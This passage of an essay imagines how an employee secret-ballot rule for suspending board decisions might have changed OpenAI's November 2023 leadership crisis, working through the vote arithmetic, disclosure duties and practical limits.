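Suppose OpenAI had adopted a rule before the crisis that let two-thirds of all employees, voting by secret ballot, suspend a board decision for 30 days while an outside lawyer investigated. The directors and the ballot's organisers would both have to publish their reasons three days before the vote, and the organisers would also have to disclose their shareholdings and any part they played in the original decision. The rule would cover more than safety, because otherwise the board could have refused a ballot by arguing that the board's announcement never mentioned safety.

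The ballot would probably have passed. With 770 employees, it would have needed 514 votes, and the letter had 747 signatures. Even if all 23 people who didn't sign had opposed the suspension, the ballot would have failed only if at least 234 signatories (31%) had declined to vote yes. Some people did sign under pressure from colleagues, but fear of OpenAI's collapse was as good a reason to vote yes in secret as it was to sign.

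But the employees would have known more when they voted. The directors would have had to explain the dismissal. They could have shown the evidence to the lawyer and published a summary, to protect the executives who had confided in them. As an organiser, Mira Murati would have had to disclose that she had taken complaints about Altman to the board. Employees might still have wanted Altman back, but they could not have said that nobody had told them why he was dismissed.

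The ballot could also have separated two demands that the letter combined, Altman's return and the directors' removal. Suspending his dismissal would have brought him back for a month, and the directors who had accused him would still have been in office when the lawyer reported. In reality, most of them had left before the investigation began. While back in the job, Altman could have put pressure on witnesses, so the rule would have needed to keep him away from the inquiry.

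It is much less likely that everybody would have waited. If the organisers had published their reasons on Monday 20 November, the vote would have taken place on Thursday, two days after the board actually gave in. Customers, investors and Microsoft would meanwhile have kept up their pressure. OpenAI might have asked Microsoft not to recruit its staff during the ballot, but agreements between companies not to hire each other's employees can break competition law.

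The rule also could not have made employees accept defeat. If 60% of the staff, or 462 people, had voted for the suspension, the ballot would have failed and the board's decision would have stood. But those 462 people would still have been free to join Microsoft the next morning, and the directors could still have lost the company.
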